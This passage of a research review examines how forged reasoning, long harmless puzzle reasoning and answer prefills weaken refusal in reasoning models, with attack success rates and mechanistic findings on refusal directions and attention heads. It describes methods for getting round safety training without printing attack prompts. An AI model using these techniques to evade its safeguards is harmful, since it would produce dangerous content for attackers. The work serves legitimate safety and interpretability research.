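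That argument is reasonable for the command experiment, where the command's wording never changed. It is harder to make for forged reasoning because, as Ye concedes, rewriting "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously" and other causes are harder to rule out.

### A warning in the system prompt

If a model takes forged text for its own reasoning, a general warning should do little good, because the warning would not seem to apply to that text. The team tested this prediction in a follow-up on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests, by adding a system prompt that told the models to look out for manipulative user messages, especially fabricated reasoning.

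With a warning in the system prompt, the attack's success rate stayed at 96% for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 88% to 83% for o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to identify the forged text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the text the system prompt described, rather than disregarding the prompt. This fits Napa and colleagues' finding that models did little better than chance at noticing altered reasoning, even after a warning.

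The result doesn't prove that role confusion is the cause, because instructions to check can fail for other reasons. Yang, Lee and colleagues told models to spot and correct their mistakes, then placed unhelpful text in their reasoning sections. The instruction's effect on accuracy ranged from a drop of five percentage points to a gain of two. Because the text was inside real reasoning tags, role confusion can't explain why the models failed to recover from it.

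### Other explanations

Models might follow forged reasoning because they tend to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. This tendency accounts for much of the effect of answer prefills, even in base models with no safety training. Forged reasoning is inside the user's message, which a tag closes before the model begins to write, so the model has no unfinished passage to complete. It can still continue the forged argument, and in one published example the model's own reasoning adopted the forged logic before it answered.

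The rewriting experiment counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If that version were right, the rewritten text should have worked nearly as well, since it argues for the same conclusion and appears in the same position. But models continue a text's style as well as its argument. A passage written in the style of reasoning may make similar reasoning more likely to follow, whether or not the model represents the passage as its own.

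Yang, Lee and colleagues nearly separated position from content by testing almost identical attack text in the reasoning section and in the user's message, where it was written from the user's point of view. Among the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, larger ones resisted the text better in the user's message, but the smallest resisted it best in the reasoning section. Position therefore changes how models respond to almost the same words. The comparison is flawed, though, because the harmful request also moved. In the reasoning version, the user asked a harmless question, so a model could resist the attack just by answering it.

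Certain phrases might also make compliance more likely by themselves. In training, the wording a model uses to reason about a permitted request would usually come shortly before a helpful answer. Forged text that copied this wording could trigger compliance directly, and CoTness would rise only because the wording is also typical of reasoning. The loss of 19 percentage points from changing a single phrase fits this explanation well. The larger loss from changing sentence structure fits less well, since clipped sentences have no obvious connection to permission.

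Researchers could test this with two sets of forged reasoning that have equal CoTness and reach the same verdict. One set would use wording that usually comes before compliance, and the other wording that usually comes before refusal. If one set succeeded more often, that would show that the wording has its own effect.

Another possibility is that models treat the safety check as already complete. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models and o4-mini to consult safety policies in their reasoning before they answer, and forged text that cites a policy and gives a verdict might lead them to skip this step. This is a narrower version of the trust argument, and it would explain why absurd reasons work, since the model would be relying on the verdict and not on the reasons for it.

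The rewritten text kept the verdict and mostly failed, so the verdict alone is not enough. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI's particular training. Ye and colleagues found success rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2, although the developers of those models may have used similar methods. A more direct test would keep the reasoning style but leave out the policy and the verdict. If the success rate then fell sharply, the attack would depend mostly on the supposedly completed check.

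### Attempts to change the role signal directly

Steering could separate role from style because it leaves the text unchanged. Mogford steered GPT-OSS-20B along the CoTness direction while it processed forged and rewritten justifications for the 16 requests. With CoTness at about 93% for both, the forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten versions 25%. CoTness seemed to make no difference.

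A further check undermined that conclusion. Mogford computed a direction from the difference between successful and refused attempts, which should have changed the model's decision if any direction could. Steering the rewritten versions towards compliance left their success rate almost unchanged, moving it from 25% to 19%. Steering the forgeries towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. If the method can barely change refusals with a direction designed for that purpose, its failure with the CoTness direction is very weak evidence for the conclusion.

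Mogford then replaced the model's activations on the forged text with those from the rewritten version. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that the role signal was responsible.

About 95% of the difference between the two sets of activations lay outside the directions that the role probe uses. Mogford treats this as a hint that role is not the real cause. This is weak evidence, because the probe uses only a few directions out of thousands, and almost all of a random difference would also lie outside them.

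In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe's directions measure the role representation but are not the ones that control it, and said that the team's early steering results had not been robust. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found the same gap between measuring and controlling. A difference-of-means direction perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. Steering along it was meant to stop the model from making up answers about invented things, but it reduced refusals and increased fabrication.

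Steering can change the effect of role in at least one setting. Tsui computed a difference-of-means direction between errors in the model's own answers and errors in user messages. Steering along it led Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to correct errors in their own answers that they would otherwise have missed. Each error was worded the same way in both conditions, so the direction reflects the error's place in the conversation rather than its style. However, the role tag and the position changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

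This is the best causal evidence that a role representation can determine whether a model accepts a false statement. But it comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that do not write out reasoning, and it concerns simple errors. Correcting a wrong sum may involve different mechanisms from rejecting an excuse for a harmful request.

### The missing link to refusal

Ye and colleagues measured CoTness and whether the attack succeeded, but not the harmfulness or refusal signals in between. Their results therefore don't show whether forged reasoning weakens either signal before the model starts to reason, or whether both stay high until the model adopts the false justification in its own reasoning.

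Research on refusal has the opposite gap. Yang and colleagues showed that compliant reasoning text can reverse refusals in R1-Llama-8B without steering, but that text was in the real reasoning section and they did not measure its CoTness. Neither study shows the role and refusal signals changing together.

Researchers could use the pairs of forged and rewritten justifications to test whether role confusion weakens refusal before the model starts to reason. Both versions in a pair contain the same request, and the same template tokens follow the user's message. Researchers could measure CoTness on the justification, then measure harmfulness and refusal at those tokens. If role confusion does weaken refusal this early, higher CoTness should go with a lower refusal signal, even among justifications in the same style. Showing that role confusion causes the lower signal would still require a way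 to steer the reasoning role, as Tsui did for errors.

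## How can long, harmless reasoning weaken refusal?

Forged reasoning contains a false argument for complying, but refusal can also weaken without one. In the attack studied in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the model writes the reasoning itself and spends most of it on a harmless puzzle. The attack got harmful answers to most test requests from every model the researchers tried.

One proposed explanation, called "refusal dilution", is that the harmful request gets a smaller share of the model's attention as harmless text builds up, and the refusal signal fades. Measurements in Qwen3-14B are fairly good evidence that the signal fades. There is less evidence that falling attention is the cause, or that length matters more than what the reasoning is about.

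### The refusal signal over 47,000 tokens

The researchers computed refusal directions for Qwen3-14B at many layers and token positions. They chose the one from layer 25 of 40, at the fourth token from the end, because ablating it reduced refusal the most. Ablating it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore strongly controls refusal when no puzzle is involved.

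To measure the effect of length, the researchers had the model reason about a puzzle for about 47,000 tokens. They made five shorter versions by cutting text from the middle, the shortest 1,000 tokens long. They paired the same puzzle with three kinds of request: harmless, plainly harmful, and harmful with a well-known jailbreak wording. For each version, they projected the activation at the last token onto the refusal direction.

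The projection fell as the reasoning got longer for both kinds of harmful request, mainly in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but weaker trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

Cutting from the middle was a good choice because it keeps the most recent words the same at every length, and readings taken inside the reasoning depend heavily on those words. It leaves a gap in every version except the longest, and a model might react to the broken text. However, the harmless requests were paired with reasoning that had the same gaps, and they showed no similar trend.

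A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured the refusal signal at the end of the puzzle, before the model had turned to the request. In the full run, the model then reasoned about the request and answered, so the signal could still recover. The experiment recorded only the projection, not whether the model went on to comply. A separate comparison of successful and failed attacks measured the signal after the whole answer, when it may simply reflect what the model had just written.

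The refusal direction may also miss part of the signal. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal directions taken from the prompt and from the reasoning usually had low cosine similarity. A direction that works well at the end of a prompt might therefore measure refusal poorly thousands of tokens into the reasoning.

### Why more text can mean less attention

Suppose that a harmful request is 50 tokens long and that a model attends equally to every token. The request gets 50% of the attention in a sequence of 100 tokens, but 1% in a sequence of 5,000.

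Real attention is not equal. Each head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(s_ik)

Here s_ij is the score that token i gives to token j. A head that responds strongly to harmful words would give the request's tokens higher scores. The table assumes those scores are 4.6 points higher than the rest, so each request token counts about 99 times as much as a token outside the request.

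| Total tokens | Request's share, equal scores | Request's share, scores 4.6 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

The selective head still gives the request half of its attention at 5,000 tokens. But if the request's score advantage stays fixed, enough extra text will shrink that share too. In a real model, the scores also change with the content and position of each token, so length alone doesn't determine the request's share.

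Researchers can correct for length by comparing the attention a passage gets with its share of the text. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) takes the tokens that receive most of a head's attention, finds the fraction that belong to an instruction, and divides this by the instruction's share of all the tokens. A score of 1 means the instruction gets its proportional share, however long the text is.

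Even a corrected share of attention does not measure influence, because a token's contribution to the refusal signal depends on both its attention weight and the information in its vector. A request with 1% of the attention could still contribute more than the rest of the text. Information about the request can also arrive indirectly, through reasoning tokens that attended to the request earlier.

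The best test is to cut one attention path and see whether the behaviour changes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) did this for 1,000 successful attacks that added text after the request. When the template tokens that precede the answer could not attend to the attacker's text, the attack nearly always failed, even when the researchers fixed the first words of the answer. Blocking other paths stopped the attack only occasionally. In Kwon's experiments, a similar cut on answer prefills removed much of the harmful content.

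### Attention to the request in Qwen3-14B

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* measures attention with a ratio:

Attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle's instructions

The ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, with the clearest decline in layers 15 to 35. Both passages are in the prompt and keep the same length as the reasoning grows, so if extra tokens only diluted attention, both amounts would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay constant. The equal-attention illustration therefore doesn't account for the request's loss of attention relative to the puzzle.

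However, the ratio can fall without any loss of attention to the request. If the request's share of attention stayed at 1.9% while the share on the puzzle's instructions rose from 10% to 12%, the ratio would fall from 0.190 to 0.158, as reported. Such a rise would be plausible, because solving the puzzle depends on its instructions. The attention measurements also stop at 4,000 tokens, so they cover only a small part of the range over which the refusal signal fell.

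The researchers next identified the heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most consistently with length. Ablating these heads weakened the refusal signal more than ablating the same number of random heads. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers. The paper is unclear about how many heads the researchers ablated, since the text describes selecting 60 and the figure captions describe ablating six.

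This is useful evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal. It doesn't show that their falling attention causes the signal to fade, because ablation removes everything a head does. The stronger effect of the earlier heads is unsurprising, since a head cannot affect readings in layers before its own. A more direct test would be to keep the long reasoning, raise the heads' attention to the request back to what it was with short reasoning, and check whether the refusal signal returns.

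Attention can also move away from a request without much extra text. *Attention Slipping* (2025) studied attacks that add 60 tokens and adjust them automatically over many steps. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate for the harmful request fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 over these steps, although the length never changed. A drop in attention therefore does not show that length caused it.

### How the reasoning section reaches the decision

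Reasoning text can affect later tokens only through attention, so some attention heads must carry information from it to the decision to refuse or comply. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, looked for such heads in Qwen3-4B, which can run with reasoning on or off. When reasoning is off, the reasoning section contains only blank space between two tags. The model gave harmful responses to 15.4% of harmful requests with reasoning off and 22.9% with it on. Three other Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

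Probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning off, probes in the later layers could also distinguish refusal from compliance at the empty reasoning section. With reasoning on, the refusal and compliance readings overlapped inside the reasoning text. But the researchers averaged these readings over many tokens, which could hide a clear signal at a few of them.

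Yan and colleagues then found heads, mostly in the lower layers, that attended strongly to the empty reasoning section as the model began its answer. Ablating these heads lowered the refusal reading more than ablating random heads did. The reasoning section therefore seems to contribute to refusal even when it contains no words.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the heads support refusal by attending less to reasoning. Their published example doesn't go that far. It shows that when reasoning was on, the head attended to the label that opens the assistant's turn. This label comes before any reasoning, so the example doesn't compare attention to long and short reasoning. If refusal normally depends on the space where the reasoning goes, filling that space with thousands of words about a puzzle could weaken the refusal signal, as the dilution account predicts. But a short passage might weaken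 it just as much, and then length would hardly matter.

### Is it the length, the topic or a lost instruction?

Long puzzle reasoning differs from ordinary reasoning in several ways. It contains more tokens, it is about something harmless, and it separates the request and any safety instructions from the answer. Each difference suggests its own control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
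|---|---|---|
| Length | Vary the length and keep the topic the same | Refusal falls as the text grows |
| Topic | Vary the topic and keep the length the same | Refusal depends on the topic |
| Lost instruction | Repeat the instruction just before the answer | Refusal recovers |

Results from the attack cannot separate these causes, because its prompts also disguise the harmful request. A pilot test in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* used undisguised requests on s1-32B, an open reasoning model. The model complied with 27% of them with almost no reasoning, 51% with the normal amount and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in R1-Llama-8B, which gave safe responses more often when they forced it to reason for longer. In both tests, the models could discuss the request in the extra reasoning, so the content of the reasoning changed along with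 its length.

The attack on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini succeeded 72% of the time with reasoning effort set to minimal, 76% at low and 68% at high. With only 50 requests, these differences are too small to show a trend, and the effort setting doesn't control reasoning length exactly.

Long prompts isolate the effect of length better, although their text comes from the user rather than the model's reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on openly harmful requests placed inside long documents. The average rate of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, falling to 55%. GPT-OSS-20B still scored 99% at the longest length, even though *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* measured a weakening refusal signal in its reasoning at only 8,000 tokens.

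The models did much worse when they had to work out the harmful aim from scattered information. On these tasks, average safe-response rates were 52% to 60% even without added text, and fell to 40% to 45% at 64,000 tokens. More reasoning effort improved refusal. Length seems to matter more when the harmful aim is hard to recognise, which may be why it has such a large effect in an attack that disguises the request.

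Longer contexts can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks for AI agents. With random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. Some of these changes may reflect a general loss of ability, because at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks.

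Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the added text matters more than its topic or harmfulness. But in their tests, the attack success rate sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the text got longer, and most of the tests also included a manipulative instruction.

There is less evidence on whether the topic of the reasoning matters. The 47,000-token experiment used only puzzle reasoning, so it can't show whether equally long reasoning about the request would have preserved the refusal signal. In the closest evidence, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on mathematics solutions of similar length but different quality. Harmful responses rose by about 15 percentage points on average when the solutions contained mental shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and by about 2 points when the researchers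 had removed the shortcuts. The kind of reasoning clearly mattered here, but the result may not carry over to a long puzzle in one conversation, because fine-tuning changes the model itself.

The best evidence that models lose track of instructions during long reasoning concerns ordinary rules, such as writing without commas. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found that models followed these rules less often when they reasoned longer before answering mathematics problems. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, but forcing one small model to keep reasoning also made it follow fewer rules.

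They then repeated the rules at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B satisfied every rule in 59% of its answers, up from 44%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%. The repetition made the text longer, so length alone cannot explain why the model had broken the rules. Placing the rules closer to the answer seems to have helped, although stating them twice may also have made them more prominent.

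Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, separated attention from length more directly. Reasoning reduced attention to the instructions in the small models they examined, and the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse. But across 13 models and two benchmarks, the length of the reasoning barely correlated with its effect on how well the models followed instructions, with coefficients from −0.18 to 0.15.

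Refusal might behave the same way, but developers train it into the model, so the text may contain only a request and no rule for the model to lose track of. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with inserted tokens is more relevant because it showed that most well-aligned models could still refuse after a long harmful prefill.

### A weakened signal or an outweighed one

Dilution and false justification could both make a model comply, but in different ways. Suppose a model refuses whenever its pull towards refusal is stronger than its pull towards compliance, and that these start at 5 and 3. Long, harmless reasoning might reduce the pull towards refusal to 2. A false justification might leave that pull at 5 but raise the pull towards compliance to 6. The model complies in both cases, and a probe that measures only the difference would give −1 each time.

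*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes harmless tokens as lowering the refusal signal. They could do this by taking attention away from the request or by actively pushing the model towards compliance, and the paper does not fully separate the two explanations. The refusal signal stayed flat for harmless requests, which favours the first. If puzzle text pushed strongly towards compliance, it should have lowered the signal for those requests too.

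*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* gives a better example of an outweighed signal. In the poorly aligned models it studied, the refusal reading stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones until the end of the reasoning, when it dropped suddenly. A small set of attention heads suppressed refusal at that point, and ablating them made the models refuse more often. Steady dilution would not produce such a late drop. But cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller, so the amount of reasoning also had some effect.

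Dilution poorly explains why forged reasoning works, since rewriting the same justification in ordinary prose removed most of its effect. But false justifications may do more than outweigh refusal. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, the harm signal fell after the model wrote an excuse for the request.

A single attack can also weaken some parts of refusal and leave others active. Yin and colleagues found this split between two groups of attention heads, and found it again in the much larger Llama-3-70B.

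## How quickly does the refusal decision flip?

The refusal signal can fade over thousands of tokens, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, or drop within a few, as in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*.

Very little text can change whether a model refuses. In chat models that do not write out reasoning, the first words of the answer largely determine whether the model refuses. In R1-Llama-8B, the first sentence of reasoning is often enough to determine this, although GPT-OSS-20B decides more gradually. These findings concern the final response, and nobody seems to have traced the refusal signal token by token while a model processes supplied reasoning.

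### Three clocks and two kinds of flip

Researchers can time a flip in tokens of the answer, sentences of reasoning, or layers within one token. These scales differ greatly because each token passes through every layer before the model can write the next one. A 28-layer model, for example, performs 560 layer updates to write a 20-token sentence.

| Clock | What researchers have measured | Tested with supplied reasoning? |
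|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the answer | How refusal falls as a prefill gets longer, and where restoring a signal brings refusal back | No, only with answer prefills |
| Sentences of reasoning | What the model does when it continues from different points in its own reasoning | Partly, with single opening sentences |
| Layers within one token | Where information that can cause refusal appears, and where refusal words become likely | No, only without an attack |

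The outcome and the internal signal can also flip at different times. The outcome depends on what the model would eventually do from a given point:

R = P(the model ends up refusing | request and text so far)

Researchers estimate R by having the model continue from the same point many times. The signal is the projection of one token's activation onto the refusal direction, and they can measure it in a single run. R might fall almost to zero after the first sentence of reasoning while the signal stays high for another 500 tokens. The signal might also dip briefly without any change in R.

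### The first words of an answer

In chat models without reasoning, safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, using 330 harmful instructions that each came with a harmful answer. At every token of the answer, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about what should come next:

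D_k = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to token v at position k, and q(v) is the probability that the base model assigns to it. Both models are given the same instruction and the same k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. This quantity, the KL divergence, is 0 when both models assign the same probability to every token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If the probabilities later become 0.5 and 0.5 for one model and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, the divergence falls to 0.02.

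Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models diverged from their base models much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. After a short stretch of the answer, both predicted similar text. Consistent with this, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers prefilled more tokens of the harmful answer.

Divergence may fall partly because the growing amount of shared text narrows what either model can plausibly write next. But training also affects it. Divergence at later tokens increased when the researchers trained on examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a different training method. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 between positions 20 and 100 with this method, compared with 3.3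 for standard training.

The first words of an answer can also reduce harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with a few words of refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma-7B, depending on the words used. These models had no safety training, so they were probably just continuing the refusal they were given.

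Newer models show the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several model families, including GPT-OSS. Refusal rates fell more slowly in Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, but were below 25% after 100 tokens.

Without an attack, models rarely start to comply and then refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 8,512 refusals from seven models with reasoning turned off. Only 31 began with compliance, and in those, the model began to refuse after a median of 22 tokens.

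### Where refusal can still return

A model might still recover after a prefill has supplied the first words of its answer. Kwon tested this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* by adding the harm direction back to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at different points in the attacked answer. The test covered 22 tokens, the first four supplied by the attacker and the other 18 written by the model.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal |
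|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole answer | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First token only | 9% |
| Whole answer, at half strength | 0% |
| Every other token | 1% |
| Every other token, at double strength | 48% |

Changing the first half of the answer worked as well as changing the whole answer, although it added only half as much in total. Changing only the second half, at double strength, added as much in total as changing the whole answer, but refusal barely rose. Position therefore mattered more than the total amount. The strength at each token also mattered, since halving it across the whole answer removed the effect.

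In a follow-up, changing only the first third of the answer, about seven tokens, restored refusal as often as changing all of it. The attacker had written more than half of those tokens. Kwon had also found that adding the harm direction only to the model's own words did almost nothing, so the change had to include the attacker's text.

The limit is not a fixed number of tokens. Steering with the harm direction at the same strength restored refusal 86% of the time after a shorter prefill, but only 6% to 12% of the time after a longer one that committed the model more firmly to answering.

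The result for the second half may also be too low. If Kwon scored only the 18 tokens that the model wrote, a change in the second half had at most 11 tokens to produce a refusal, but the late refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* typically began after 22 tokens.

Kwon then tried a broader change, shifting the model's activations in attacked answers toward those in normal refusals. Using 260 requests, Kwon averaged the activations at one layer over the early words of normal refusals and subtracted the same average for attacked answers. On 100 other requests, adding this difference to the first half of the attacked answers raised the refusal rate from almost 0% to 74%. The rate was 78% when Kwon added it to the whole answer and 13% when Kwon added it only to the first token. A random change of equal size restored no refusals.

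The method worked nearly as well in Phi-3-mini, where refusal reached 69%, compared with 2% for the random control. It was also fairly selective, since refusals of harmless requests under the same prefill rose only from 12% to 18% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This is stronger causal evidence than the harm-direction experiment provides, because random changes restored some refusals there. However, the words of a normal refusal produce their own activations, so the copied state probably includes activity associated with writing an apology. The experiment shows that a change early in the answer can reverse the outcome, but not that the outcome is normally determined there.

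### One sentence of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so whether it refuses could be settled at many points. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for that point by splitting reasoning traces into sentences. They kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on, and measured how much the compliance scores varied at each stage.

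The experiment used 32 prompts on each of two models. In R1-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start of the reasoning and stayed low. In many cases it disappeared after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation fell gradually over the whole trace.

The average can fall gradually even if each trace settles abruptly, because the traces may settle at different sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues also plotted individual traces, and those from GPT-OSS-20B changed more gradually. This supports their interpretation, but they published these plots for only three prompts per model.

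The plots also stretch or shrink every trace to the same length, so one sentence takes up more of a short trace than of a long one. If GPT-OSS-20B wrote shorter traces, its outcomes could appear to settle more slowly even if they took no more sentences to settle. Ten continuations also give only a rough estimate of R, since an outcome with a 10% chance would not appear in any of the ten about a third of the time.

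Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the contrast. But the two models also differ in size and in much of their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distillation.

### Nearly identical openings

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the first sentence on its own. They took five openings that R1-Llama-8B had written for the same harmful request and had the model continue from each one 15 times. They also gave the openings to R1-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the same teacher but started from a different base model.

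| Opening | Mean compliance, R1-Llama-8B | Mean compliance, R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Openings A and E meant nearly the same thing, but A almost always led to full compliance and E always led to refusal. They restated the request from slightly different standpoints, and neither argued that the request was acceptable. Standpoint does not fully explain the results, because opening C had a similar standpoint to A and B but usually led to refusal in R1-Llama-8B.

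The pattern largely carried over to R1-Qwen-7B, with opening C as the main exception. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited associations between particular openings and outcomes from DeepSeek-R1. They did not test DeepSeek-R1 or try openings from R1-Qwen-7B on R1-Llama-8B. A model with a different teacher would also be useful to test, because the same openings might affect many models this way.

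For R1-Qwen-7B, the openings were a mild form of prefilled reasoning, since another model had written them. One sentence could therefore change the outcome without giving the model a false justification. This makes longer attacks on these models harder to interpret, because the wording of the first sentence may explain much of an argument's success.

### Why these prompts settle so clearly

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the 32 prompts because their outcomes varied between traces but little among answers that followed the same trace. For each prompt, the standard deviation of the scores had to be at least 0.43 across all answers and average no more than 0.03 within a trace. If every answer scores 0 or 1, five traces can meet both conditions only if two lead to one outcome and three to the other, because a split of one against four gives a standard deviation of 0.40.

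This selection guarantees that the variation starts high and ends near zero, so the fall itself is not a finding. The experiment can still show where in the reasoning the outcome settles. The evidence that reasoning affects refusal at all comes from the separate variance experiment, which covered the full set of prompts.

Such prompts are also unusual for GPT-OSS-20B. Its average standard deviation across all prompts was 0.045, so at most about one prompt in ten could have reached 0.43. For R1-Llama-8B, the limit is about half of the prompts. Like the variance experiment, this one provides little evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

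Another experiment avoids this selection, although it pushes models towards refusal. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made models begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Qwen-7B. Longer phrases, of up to eight tokens, did not work consistently better. One token can therefore change many outcomes in these models, probably by changing the reasoning that follows. The experiment doesn't show that an equally short opening could reverse a firm refusal.

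### Layers within one token

Researchers have so far timed refusal layer by layer only as it forms, and only without supplied reasoning. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

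In an example from Qwen2.5-3B, copying activations at the harmful word triggered refusal even in early layers, which is unsurprising because those layers mostly represent the word itself. At the next token, copying had almost no effect in the early layers but a very strong effect in the middle layers. The effect weakened over later tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the layers where copying could trigger refusal were deeper at tokens further past the harmful word.

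Hu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its refusal in the middle layers just after it reads the harmful word. But the copied activations also carry information about harm, so they might make the model register the request as harmful, with refusal forming only in later layers. The experiment locates information that is enough to cause refusal, which may not be the refusal decision itself.

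Refusal words become likely only in the late layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* examined Qwen2.5-7B by converting the activations after each of its 28 layers into predictions for the next token. "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, but it ranked first in all 17 cases by layer 23. The paper cautions that this abrupt change does not show which layers cause the decision.

In a reasoning model, the first token is a weaker indicator of whether the model will refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the deep layers of distilled models favoured casual, agreeable opening words over refusal words, whether the model later complied or refused. Those words began the model's reasoning and did not settle its answer.

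### When the signal and the outcome disagree

Two studies have traced refusal signals through reasoning that models wrote themselves, and they find the main drop in different places. Both tested R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B on harmful requests.

Yang, Yu and colleagues compared distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Their refusal signals were partly aligned while the models read the request. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but fell in the distilled ones. Relative to the average size of the readings, this gap widened by 189% for R1-Llama-8B but only 20% for R1-Qwen-7B.

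This drop is not a reliable sign that the model will comply. R1-Llama-8B's signal also fell noticeably on harmless requests, which the model had no reason to refuse. The comparison is also uneven, because a chat model starts its refusal at the first token, while a distilled model starts reasoning there. That difference may account for much of the drop.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* measured refusal with a probe trained on the last token of refusals and ordinary responses. The probe's refusal score dropped mainly at the tokens that close the reasoning, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop there, and in some the score rose.

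Both findings could be correct. The signal might dip at the first token, recover during the reasoning and fall again at the end. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* scales each run to 100 positions, which could hide a one-token dip. The studies also used different measures, one averaged across layers and the other from the last layer, so the two signals may not be the same.

Neither study had the model continue repeatedly from the points where the signal fell, so their traces don't show whether R changed there. Yamaguchi and colleagues did measure R for R1-Llama-8B and found that the outcome often settled in the first sentence. When it did, a late drop in the signal would come after the outcome was predictable. The drop could still be a necessary step, because switching off the attention heads behind it made poorly aligned models refuse more often.

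It is also uncertain how quickly the refusal decision flips during attacks. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* took measurements at the end of reasoning traces of different lengths, not at every token of one trace. Chua and colleagues measured late refusal signals in answers, not in reasoning. Yang and colleagues replaced R1-Llama-8B's reasoning but didn't track the refusal signal through the new text.

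It is therefore unknown whether supplied reasoning lowers the refusal signal before the outcome changes, after it changes, or not at all. An outcome that looks settled during the reasoning may still change, since some models go back to refusing when they start the answer.

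## Why does supplied reasoning sometimes fail to change the outcome?

Supplied reasoning often fails to make a model comply. Some models go back to refusing as soon as the reasoning ends, and others reject the attacker's text while still reasoning. An attack that works on one model or with one kind of text may therefore fail with another.

Two explanations have fairly good support. A model gets another chance to refuse when the supplied reasoning ends, and text that doesn't resemble the model's own reasoning affects it less. A model may also compare the reasoning with the request. Noticing that somebody else wrote the text seems to matter less, since models often resist text they take to be their own.

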